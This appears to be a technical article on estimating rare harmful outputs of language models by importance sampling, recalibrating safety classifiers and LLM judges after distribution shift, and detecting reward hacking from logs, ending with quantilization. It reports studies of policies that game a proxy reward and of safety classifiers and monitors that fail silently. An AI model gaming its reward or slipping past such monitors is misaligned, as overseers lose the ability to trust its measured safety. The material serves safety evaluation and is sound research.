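| Original's share a | Whole responses, any length | Token by token, 10 tokens | Token by token, 100 tokens | Token by token, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 38,000 | 7.6 × 10²² |

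Weights can be useless even below these limits. If the copy gives each token of a harmful response half the probability that the original does, then with a = 0.5 the ratio for each token is 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33, and the weight over 100 tokens is about 3 × 10¹².

The KL divergence is finite in all these cases, but its limit is T · log(1/a), which is 69 nats for 100 tokens and a = 0.5. With a divergence that large, importance sampling could need about 10³⁰ samples.

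Letting the original take over early is more useful. The ratio for every later token is one, so if the copy influences only the first ten tokens and a is 0.5, the weight can't exceed 1,024. Xun and colleagues also found that combining a sampler with the original model in this way greatly reduced the KL divergence when it was high. But a short opening may not be enough to make some kinds of harm more likely.

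Mixing whole responses limits how much the variance can grow, but it isn't enough to find rare harmful responses. With a = 0.1, a thousand draws include only about 100 from the original model, and those will almost never contain a one-in-a-million response.

### Harm that the proposal never reaches

The most dangerous error occurs when the proposal produces one kind of harm often and another hardly ever. Suppose a model writes a fraud script with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶ and gives dangerous medical advice with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶, for a total harm rate of 10⁻⁵. The proposal is an altered copy of the model that writes fraud scripts 40% of the time, with each script 100,000 times as likely as before, but gives dangerous medical advice no more often than the original.

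| | No medical advice in 1,000 draws | One case of medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a run | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Typical estimate (truth: 0.00001) | 0.000004 | 0.001 |
| Typical 95% interval | 0.0000037 to 0.0000043 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

In nearly every run, the estimate is 60% too low and its standard error is only 4% of the estimate. The roughly 400 harmful responses have equal weights, so their effective sample size is also about 400. The mean weight helped detect the problem in the earlier example of insecure code, but it can't help here, because the missing advice accounts for only 0.000006 of the model's probability. The rare run that reveals the problem gives an estimate about 100 times too high, so an analyst might discard it, as in the earlier example.

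Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation have studied this problem in detail. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that it occurs with a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the probability that a draw is above γ or below −kγ, using a proposal centred on γ. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true probability is 0.0014, mostly from draws below −3. The proposal almost never produces such draws, so a typical estimate is 0.00003, about 44 times too low. As γ grows, the true relative error increases exponentially, while the relative error calculated from the sample usually grows far more slowly.

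In a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but in most settings its stated relative error was under 5%. The method worked well with two bell curves. In a simulation of an automated car following a human driver, the single-curve version again gave stable estimates, but they were lower than those from a version with 64 curves, which suggests it missed some kinds of crash.

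The same risk applies when Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose an altered copy. The method scores each candidate on the harmful responses in a trial sample, so kinds of harm missing from that sample don't affect the choice. For one question, they estimate Phi-4's rate of harm at 5 × 10⁻¹². The true rate may be that low, but an altered copy that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer could produce the same estimate.

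Liu and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem in language models. They tuned several methods to estimate how often a model's stories reach a certain toxicity score, and the method of Angell and colleagues was only 3% off. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, 58% below the true rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Even a perfect proposal for the original threshold would fail here, because it never produces the milder stories that count only under the lower one.

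### Covering more kinds of harm

The standard remedy is to sample from a mixture with a separate component for each failure region. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) does this for driving simulations, centring each component on the most likely failure in its region. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) also combines several proposals to capture different ways a system can fail. For a language model, an analyst could make several altered copies, each more prone to a different kind of harm, and generate each response entirely from one copy chosen at random. Xun and colleagues found that mixing their best samplers improved coverage without making the samples less realistic.

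A mixture can cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of or found. Arief and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating an upper limit on the failure rate. They assume that if a disturbance causes a crash, every more extreme disturbance does too. A safe test therefore shows that all milder conditions are also safe, and they count every condition not shown to be safe as a possible failure. Text has no such ordering, so this guarantee doesn't apply to language models.

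An easy check is to collect harmful responses to the same prompt from other sources, such as human testers or user reports, and calculate their weights. In the example above, dangerous medical advice has a weight of 1, while a fraud script has a weight of 0.00001. That difference would reveal the gap in the proposal's coverage even though the proposal never produced the advice. Checking only the proposal's own harmful responses can show whether they are realistic, but not which harmful responses it misses.

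Liu and colleagues generate every token with the original model, so they need no separate proposal. At intervals, their method copies promising partial responses and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate is right on average, regardless of how it chooses which responses to copy. In the toxic-story test, the best version was as accurate as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. But a version that grouped the partial responses at random returned zero in 91% of runs, even though its estimates are also right on average.

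Pernice and Aranguri instead measure how often a series of blends between the original model and a less safe version comply with harmful requests, then extend the trend to the original. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to identify which prompts would produce harm at least once in 100,000 tries, and it outperformed importance sampling. It depends on the trend staying linear on a logarithmic scale, which they observed but can't guarantee. A kind of harm that is common only in the original model would not follow that trend.

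### Scoring the estimators

Comparing these methods fairly is difficult because many estimates are exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero makes the average logarithmic error infinite, while leaving the zeros out hides the worst failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate μ and an estimate m, it is

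∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = m

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when m is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 gives the same loss to an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high. With α = 2, the low estimate's loss is 4.8 times as large. The loss is also proper, which means that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its best estimate.

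They applied it to Wu and Hilton's task, using tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's method, which searches the model's activations in stages, was best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized more, an older activation method did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer may reasonably prefer that method for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but perhaps not for deciding where to send a small team of reviewers.

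Calculating this loss requires the true rate, so it can help choose a method but can't check a new estimate. The average loss can also miss rare, very large errors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the error that 95% of repeated runs stay within. It tests more than 300 events whose true probability can be established separately, some as rare as 10⁻⁹. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, its importance-sampling method had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude with 128 samples per estimate. With an error that large, the true probability behind an estimate of 10⁻⁸ could easily be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The method can still distinguish a one-in-a-thousand failure from a one-in-100-million failure. For the rarest events in the most easily checked setting, it took over 800 times less computation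 than ordinary sampling, even including training.

### When the judge is wrong

All these estimates measure how often the judge calls a response harmful. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share φ of harmless ones, the measured rate is

sμ + φ(1 − μ)

Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is μ = 10⁻⁶, and the judge flags every harmful response (s = 1) but also flags a fraction φ = 0.001 of harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 0.001, a thousand times too high, and only about one in a thousand flagged responses is harmful. To keep false positives from adding more than 10% to the estimate, φ would have to be below 10⁻⁷. Testing the judge on a thousand harmless responses can't establish that, because even if it flags none of them, φ is only probably below 0.003.

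False positives could also inflate the results of repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of questions would have at least one flagged response in 10,000 samples, even if every response was harmless. The figure of 17.9% for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate on that model's responses was no more than about 2 in 100,000, if the rate was similar for every question. Other models may give evasive answers that are easier to misjudge.

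Importance sampling makes these errors harder to notice. Suppose an altered copy produces harm in 40% of its responses, spread evenly across all kinds of harm. A typical harmful response has a weight of 0.0000025, while a harmless one has a weight of about 1.7. In 1,000 draws, the judge sees about 400 harmful responses and wrongly flags an average of 0.6 harmless ones. Someone who reads a random selection of the flagged responses will conclude that the judge is excellent. But a single false positive raises the estimate from 0.000001 to about 0.0017. At least one false positive occurs in 45% of runs, and the other 55% give the right answer.

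False negatives do less damage if they are spread evenly. A judge that misses 20% of harmful responses makes the estimate 20% too low. But if the judge never recognises one kind of harm, the estimate will leave that kind out whatever proposal is used.

Reviewers should read the flagged responses from the highest weight to the lowest, because the most heavily weighted ones determine the estimate. They should also read some of the altered copy's unflagged responses, because any harm the judge misses will usually be much more common in that copy's output than in the original model's.

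## Recalibrating a safety classifier after its inputs change

A safety classifier estimates how likely a prompt or response is to be harmful. Developers choose its threshold using labelled examples from a particular period, and the threshold may be wrong once users start sending different prompts. Labelling new prompts takes time, so a developer may try to reweight the old examples instead.

### Conformal prediction

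Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Take n labelled calibration prompts that the classifier did not train on.
2. Score each one as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label.
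3. For an error rate ε, set the threshold at the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score.
4. For a new prompt, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 300 calibration prompts and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 271st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.6. A prompt that the classifier rates 70% likely to be harmful gets only the label "harmful", because that label scores 0.3 and the other scores 0.7. A prompt rated 50% likely gets both labels. The system abstains whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one label, and a person can then review the prompt.

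If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 271 at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is. But this guarantee is an average over all prompts. If only 5% of prompts are harmful, a system that calls everything harmless is right 95% of the time and meets the 90% target.

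### Adding the weights

After covariate shift, the 301 places are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, imagine knowing all n + 1 examples but not which one is new. The chance that a particular example is the new one is its importance weight divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. For a new prompt x, the threshold is therefore the smallest t for which

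Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration scores up to t ≥ (1 − ε) · (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where the sum on the right covers all the calibration prompts. The new prompt's own weight, w(x), appears only on the right, because its score is unknown and the method assumes the worst. If no t is large enough, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. A constant factor in the weights cancels, so the odds from a classifier that tells old prompts from new will do.

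Suppose 270 of the 300 calibration prompts are casual and 30 are medical, while new traffic is half casual and half medical. Each casual prompt then gets a weight of 0.56, and each medical prompt gets a weight of 5. Suppose also that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 for casual prompts and from 0 to 1 for medical ones.

| | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a medical prompt | 0.20 | 0.83 |
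| Coverage on the new traffic | 59% | 92% |
| Medical prompts that get both labels | 0% | 66% |

Reweighting restores the coverage but doesn't improve the classifier, so the system now abstains on two thirds of the medical prompts.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights from a classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between data splits than it had without a shift, and with only five features, the effective sample size (ESS) predicted the increase fairly accurately.

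### Collapsed weights in four safety classifiers

Safety classifiers have far more features. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The small classifiers convert each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the large ones use about 4,000.

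The first part of the study was a shift detector, which compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. The detector raised an alarm in all 800 simulated streams. In 86.8% of them, it raised no alarm before the shift began and none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But on harmless traffic from a wider mix of sources, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

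The second part used reweighting to restore coverage to the target of 0.90. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish the 300 calibration prompts from the new ones by their embeddings, then clipped the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10. Each cell below gives coverage on 200 new prompts without and then with the weights, followed by the ESS.

| Classifier | Before the shift | Public jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with optimised suffixes |
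|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.91 | 0.83 → 0.99 (88) | 0.40 → 0.79 (46) | 0.59 → 0.61 (206) |
| Text-Moderation | 0.88 | 0.79 → 0.81 (300) | 0.37 → 0.37 (300) | 0.90 → 0.90 (300) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.56 (300) | 0.18 → 0.19 (300) | 0.63 → 0.73 (300) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.77 (300) | 0.19 → 0.20 (300) | 0.47 → 0.53 (300) |

For the last three classifiers, the logistic regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a very high probability of being old, so every weight fell to the lower limit of 0.1. Because all 300 weights were equal, they did not correct for the change in prompts, but the effective sample size (ESS) was still 300, the maximum possible.

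### The weight of the new prompt

Tibshirani and colleagues' method would have made this failure obvious. When old and new prompts are perfectly separated, a new prompt is identified as almost certainly new, so its own weight is at the upper limit of 10. Leong's code instead gave every new prompt a weight of 1.

| | New prompt's weight is 10 | New prompt's weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 300 × 0.1 + 10 = 40 | 300 × 0.1 + 1 = 31 |
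| New prompt's share | 25% | 3% |
| Most that the calibration scores can add up to | 75% | 97% |
| Threshold for 90% coverage | Infinite | 279th smallest score |
| Result | Both labels for every new prompt | Sets that look normal |

In the first column, the calibration scores can never reach 90% of the total weight, so the system abstains on every new prompt and somebody notices the failure. Any weight above 3.3 has the same effect. In the second column, the threshold moves from the 271st score to the 279th regardless of the data. This shift explains at least part of the small gains in the coverage table.

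Correcting the weight alone would not have revealed the problem, because Leong's code returns the largest calibration score instead of infinity when the calibration scores can't reach the target.

### What fewer features can repair

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. The ESS fell to 19.6 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma, even though coverage improved. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Leong did not measure coverage after compression on the other two shifts.

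An effective sample size of 19.6 is small for setting a threshold. If that figure is accurate, coverage would typically vary by 6 or 7 percentage points between calibration samples, so the coverage of 0.885 is partly due to chance.

Some of the separation came from memorisation. Leong tested Text-Moderation with the random-split check described earlier, using 300 "old" and 200 "new" reference prompts. The logistic regression still classified 94% of its training prompts correctly but did no better than chance on held-out ones. This overfitting lowered the ESS from 300 to 147. The ESS can then climb back to 300 when the weights collapse completely. DeBERTa passed the same test with an ESS of about 289. Leong did not run the test on the two large classifiers.

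A more basic flaw in the study is that all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. The calibration scores contain no information about how the classifier scores harmful prompts, and reweighting harmless prompts can't add it. This is support mismatch, and a logistic regression that separates the two groups perfectly may be correct. Compressing the embeddings makes the groups harder to tell apart but doesn't add any harmful prompts to the calibration set.

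Coverage can still rise, because a higher threshold adds labels to the sets. Leong didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels, so the improvement to 0.885 might come largely from abstentions. These flaws weaken the evidence that compression restores useful predictions, but not the evidence that the weights collapsed.

### Bounds for estimated weights

The coverage guarantee weakens if the weights are estimates. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a bound from Lei and Candès, under which the average loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error of the weights. Collapsed weights are equivalent to setting every weight to one, which makes the bound equal to the total variation distance between old and new prompts. That distance is close to 1 when the prompts barely overlap, so the bound no longer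 guarantees any coverage.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) fits a ratio that can't exceed a limit, then estimates how much probability the limit removed. True weights average one, so if the clipped weights average 0.97 on a separate sample of old prompts, about 3% is missing, and raising the coverage target from 90% to 93% makes up for it. The collapsed weights averaged 0.1, which would mean that 90% was missing and no target below 100% was safe. But the estimate of the missing share is only as accurate as the fitted ratio.

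Pournaderi's own results apply to the particular calibration set a developer has. The usual guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and about half of them give slightly less coverage than promised. In one example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the old population to about 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of 21. Under earlier bounds, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller than it is. Pournaderi replaces the 21 with the average weight over the highest-weighted 5% of new cases, where 5% is the permitted error rate. That average is 5.2, so 10,000 calibration examples count as about 1,900 instead of 480.

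The saving is possible because the subgroup's share of prompts is smaller than the permitted error rate. This is a reason for caution with a safety classifier, because a system with 95% coverage can still be wrong about every prompt in the subgroup. If the subgroup is prompts about nerve agents, the developer needs a separate coverage target for it.

In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) finds that heavy-tailed weights slow convergence here too. When the weights have infinite variance, the coverage error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

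Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove a bound that separates the sources of error. With high probability,

actual error rate ≤ ε + Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_shift + sampling error

Here Δ_w is the average absolute error of the weights, and Δ_s is half the largest difference in error rate between any two inputs. If Δ_w is 0.2 and Δ_s is 0.5, the error rate could be 20% when the target is 10%. Because the two are multiplied, their product is small if either the weights are accurate or the score makes errors about equally often on every kind of input. Δ_shift measures how far the relation between input and label has changed, and nobody can estimate it from unlabelled inputs.

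Lou and Luo also found a silent failure unlike Leong's. They recalibrated a classifier of clothing images after harder images became more common, aiming to keep the error rate at or below 10% in at least 95% of trials. When the model that estimated the ratios was given the classifier's probabilities along with summaries such as its uncertainty, 6.5% of trials exceeded the 10% limit. When it was given only the raw probabilities, it missed much of the shift and the weights were too even. In that case, 28% of trials exceeded the limit, but the ESS stayed near 80% of the sample and no overlap check gave a warning.

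Too many features can separate the two groups completely, while too few or the wrong ones can hide the difference between them. Either mistake can produce a high ESS. Avoiding a collapse is not evidence that the 32 chosen dimensions contain what affects the classifier's errors.

### Monitoring for shifts that weights cannot repair

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the reweighting is working while the system runs. For each new labelled input, it calculates the weighted share of scores at least as high as the new input's score. If the weights are right and the relation between input and label is unchanged, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

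The method bets against that, starting with one unit of imaginary money and multiplying it by 1 + b(share − 0.5) at each step, where b is −1, 0 or 1. If new scores are so high that the share stays near 0.05, betting on low values (b = −1) gains 45% a step and passes 100 units after 13 inputs. If nothing is wrong, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%.

A second monitor looks only at the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. Together the two suggest a cause.

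| Inputs have changed | Weighted scores look wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mild covariate shift that the weights correct |
| Yes | Yes | A covariate shift too large to correct |
| No | Yes | A change in the relation between input and label |

The middle row is the least certain, since the relation may have changed at the same time as the inputs.

On image data with slight changes in brightness, an unweighted monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH raised an alarm only when the changes were severe. On three tabular datasets where the relation between input and label changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 inputs to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly.

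All those inputs had labels, but the inputs to a deployed safety classifier usually don't. If reviewers label one prompt in a hundred, a delay of 116 labels is a delay of 11,600 prompts. The detector in Leong's study needs no labels, but it can't distinguish a harmless change of topic from a loss of accuracy.

Another approach is to adjust the threshold continually as errors are found. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) combine these updates with weights that favour past prompts similar to the current one. They conclude that the updates, not the weights, control errors in the long run. A developer with a steady supply of labels may therefore gain little from importance weights, but the updates can't be run without labels.

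### Language-model judges in a new domain

Conformal prediction can also turn a language-model judge's score into an interval that should contain the human rating. The interval may become unreliable when the judge moves to another topic or scores another model. In *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, Noh and colleagues (2026) argue that a full text contains too much information for its density ratio to be useful. They convert each input into a short structured description of what explains the judge's errors, and calculate the weights from that description. In their tests across models, response policies and topics, the rate at which intervals contained the human rating was closer to the target than with the alternatives.

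This is a better principle than keeping the directions of greatest variance. If a judge overrates long answers, length belongs in the description even if it accounts for little of the variation in the embeddings. But the guarantee fails if the judge's errors depend on something the description leaves out. *Range-GRPO* (2026) already uses the method inside reinforcement learning, where each update to the policy changes the responses the judge scores.

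A different correction suits cases where the mix of labels changes but each label's inputs stay the same. Solving the earlier formula for a judge's measured rate, m, gives the true rate of harm, where s and φ are again the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge flags:

(m − φ) / (s − φ)

With s = 0.8, φ = 0.05 and m = 0.20, the estimated rate of harmful responses is 20%, even if only 2% of the calibration responses were harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a human-labelled calibration set to correct for both error rates, and its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those rates. Conformal prediction also has a correction for a changed mix of labels, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas. Leong's shift was closer to a change in the mix of labels, but none of these corrections works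 when the calibration set has no harmful examples.

The two error rates must also hold for the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one calibration for two models can rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Suppose model A gives good answers 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge passes 90% of A's good answers and 10% of its bad ones, but B writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 95% of its good answers and 30% of its bad ones. Applying A's error rates to both models gives estimates of 70% for A and 78% for B. With 10,000 answers from each, B's false lead is nearly ten standard errors, ignoring uncertainty in the calibration.

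### Checks, and a small labelled sample

A developer who wants to reuse old labels can check most of this before any new ones arrive:

1. Count the calibration examples of each label. If harmful ones are missing or very few, no reweighting will help.
2. Run the earlier checks on the estimated ratios (held-out accuracy, a random split and the average weight), and report the share of weights at each clipping limit beside the ESS.
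3. Give each new prompt its own weight, allow an infinite threshold, and report how often the system abstains.

None of these checks can reveal a change in the relation between input and label, or a ratio model that missed the shift. Detecting either requires labeling new prompts. About 70 random prompts are usually enough to tell 80% coverage from 90%, and about 250 to tell 85% from 90%. Coverage as low as Llama Guard's 55.5% would be obvious from 30.

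A random sample may contain very few harmful prompts, so the developer should also collect some deliberately, for instance from user reports and prompts the classifier was unsure about, and calculate coverage on them separately. Even with no errors on 50 harmful prompts, the developer can conclude only that the error rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 6%.

The new labels can also replace the old ones. Ordinary conformal prediction on 100 randomly chosen new prompts needs no ratios, and its coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points from sample to sample. That is half the variation to expect from Llama Guard's 300 reweighted prompts, which had an effective sample size of about 20.

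## When training or an adversary acts on the ratio

The guarantees for importance weighting assume that the analyst chose the target before looking at the samples. Training instead compares many policies on the same logs and keeps the one with the best weighted estimate, so it favours policies whose errors raise their estimates. If 100 equally good policies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the one with the highest estimate will appear about 0.125 better than it is. Training can do further damage by changing the weights themselves, because the policy supplies the numerator of every weight.

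### Avoiding the logged actions

Swaminathan and Joachims studied this kind of learning in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015). The logs record each prompt, the action the old policy took, the probability of that action and the resulting loss. The obvious method is to pick the policy with the lowest weighted loss. They warned that tiny logged probabilities can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong, but the method can fail even when every logged probability is 25%.

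Suppose the logs contain 1,000 different prompts, each with one action that the old policy picked at random from four. Every action has a loss of 1, so every policy's true loss is 1.

| New policy | Weight of each logged action | Estimated loss | Estimate after subtracting 2 from every loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the logged action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random from the four | 1 | 1 | −1 |
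| Always takes the logged action | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The policy with the lowest estimated loss is the one that avoids everything in the logs. Subtracting 2 from every loss reverses the ranking, so that the policy that memorised the logs comes first, even though every policy's true loss falls by the same amount, from 1 to −1.

Swaminathan and Joachims called this problem "propensity overfitting", where a propensity is the probability of an action. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) points out that they gave an example but no formal definition. It describes the version with positive rewards, where training maximises the sum of the weights instead of the policy's value.

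The plain estimate is still right on average for any policy chosen in advance, because that policy's weights average one over repeated logs. This isn't true of a policy built from the logs. Adding more prompts doesn't help if the policy is flexible enough to avoid each logged action separately. Penalizing the variance of the estimate doesn't help either, because a thousand zeros have no variance. Logging each prompt 20 times would help here, since any one of the four actions would be missing from a prompt's logs only 0.3% of the time, but a language model has far too many possible responses for this to work.

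### What self-normalising leaves

If the estimate is self-normalised, meaning it is divided by the sum of the weights, adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to every policy's estimate, so the order of the policies stays the same. For example, if every loss is 1, the estimate is 1 for any policy with at least one positive weight. The estimate is undefined for a policy that avoids all the logged actions, because its weights sum to zero.

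But a policy can still favour records whose loss was low by chance. Suppose a coin toss sets each logged loss to 0 or 1 whatever the action, so every policy's true loss is 0.5, and 500 of the 1,000 records have a loss of 0. Training produces a policy that takes the logged action half the time on those 500 records and never on the others, so the weights are 2 and 0 respectively. The estimated loss is 0, with or without self-normalising. The weights average exactly 1 and the ESS is 500 out of 1,000, so neither looks abnormal.

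Self-normalising also creates a new problem if the policy can choose actions that the old policy never tried. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that training can then raise the estimate by shrinking its denominator. Suppose a policy spends half its time on logged actions with a reward of 1 and half on logged actions with a reward of 0, for an estimate of 0.5. If it replaces the second half with untried actions whose true reward is −1, the estimate rises to 1 while the true average falls to 0. The only warning is that the average weight falls to 0.5.

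An additive correction is another way to remove the dependence on the constant. It chooses a baseline b and estimates

b + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − b)

A policy that avoids all the logged actions then gets an estimate of b, so avoiding them gives it no advantage if b is the average logged loss. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) favours this kind of correction. But in the coin-toss example, the estimate is still zero with b = 0.5.

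Developers can correct for lucky records by evaluating the chosen policy on a second set of logs that was not used in training. The policy is fixed by then, so the usual guarantees apply again, provided the logs cover the actions it takes. Developers who keep adjusting the policy until it does well on the second set will need a third set. The second set must also be free of false records, because adding one false record with a weight of 50 to a set of 1,000 real records can move the plain estimate of a harm rate by about 0.05.

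As described earlier, ratio estimators can also overfit, and policies can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### Low ESS and reward hacking

Reward hacking raises the reward used in training (the proxy) while the quality people want gets worse. A hacked policy often does things the old policy rarely did, so a collapse in the ESS might seem like a sign of hacking. An August 2026 post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model.

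The model played Wordle, in which a player has six guesses to find a secret word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The experiment allowed only 156 words, few enough to calculate every weight exactly. The proxy gave more credit for right letters in the wrong place than for letters in the right place, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly. The old policy played the 2,000 logged games and made 15% of its guesses at random.

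Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed. The author therefore trained policies to imitate a script that pursued the proxy, and certified a policy as hacked if its proxy reward rose and its true score fell. The author then ran off-policy evaluation on three of the four certified policies. The table gives the ESS as a share of the logged games. "Rare guesses" are those that the old policy would make only through random exploration.

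| New policy | ESS | Rare guesses | Estimated proxy reward | Actual proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.64 | 5% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Honest improver | 0.03 | 1% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Imitated the script, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 12% | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 16% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solved more games | 0.00 | 15% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
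| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 15% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

All three hackers had an ESS of 0.00, but the best honest improver, at 0.03, also fell below the preset limit of 0.05. Low ESS shows that a policy has departed from the data, but not why. It also doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, since two of the estimates with very low ESS were exactly right. An analyst with only the logs couldn't tell those two from the mild hacker's estimate, which was off by 0.12.

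The policy in the fourth row was selected on noise. It was first certified as a hacker because its true score appeared to fall by 0.051. Two repeats of the same training changed the score by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the certification.

The author also compared one hacker with a harmless policy whose weights had similar variance. Four of six diagnostics, including the ESS, tended to look worse for the hacker. But none passed a predefined test, which compared how closely each diagnostic tracked the gap between proxy and true score with how closely it tracked the variance of the weights. The hacker's gap was itself estimated from collapsed weights, so the test could not have shown much whether the diagnostics passed or failed.

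The share of rare guesses separates the policies better and could help decide which to test first. However, a hacker that kept to familiar words might go undetected, and an honest policy that favored unusual words might be flagged. The study used one random seed for its off-policy estimates, one kind of hack and games of at most six turns. Real hacking can also occur with a high ESS, as in the earlier example of a coding model whose insecure programs never appeared in the logs.

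### A limit on the largest ratio

A developer can limit the ratio before training instead of measuring it afterward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted policy by proxy reward, keeps the top share s of that policy's probability, and picks at random from that share. With s = 0.1, it picks from the highest-ranked tenth of what the trusted policy would do.

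Let q be the trusted policy and p the quantilizer. Each action that survives the cut becomes 1/s times as likely as before, and the others have probability zero, so w(y) = p(y)/q(y) never exceeds 1/s. If c(y) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

Σ p(y)c(y) = Σ q(y)w(y)c(y) ≤ (1/s) · Σ q(y)c(y)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/s times the trusted policy's. The proof works for any policy whose ratio never exceeds 1/s, and it doesn't require knowing which actions are costly.

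Suppose one in 100,000 replies from a company's support staff costs the company $50,000, an average of $0.50 per reply. A quantilizer with s = 0.01 loses at most $50 per reply on average. A system that always gives the reply with the highest proxy reward could lose $50,000 every time, if the disastrous reply scores best. Even $50 per reply may be too much, and the company can rely on that limit only if it knows its staff's rate is that low.

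No other policy with the same largest ratio has a better guarantee, because an adversary who knows the policy can put the whole cost on the action with that ratio and turn the inequality into an equality. The quantilizer also earns the most proxy reward of any policy within the limit.

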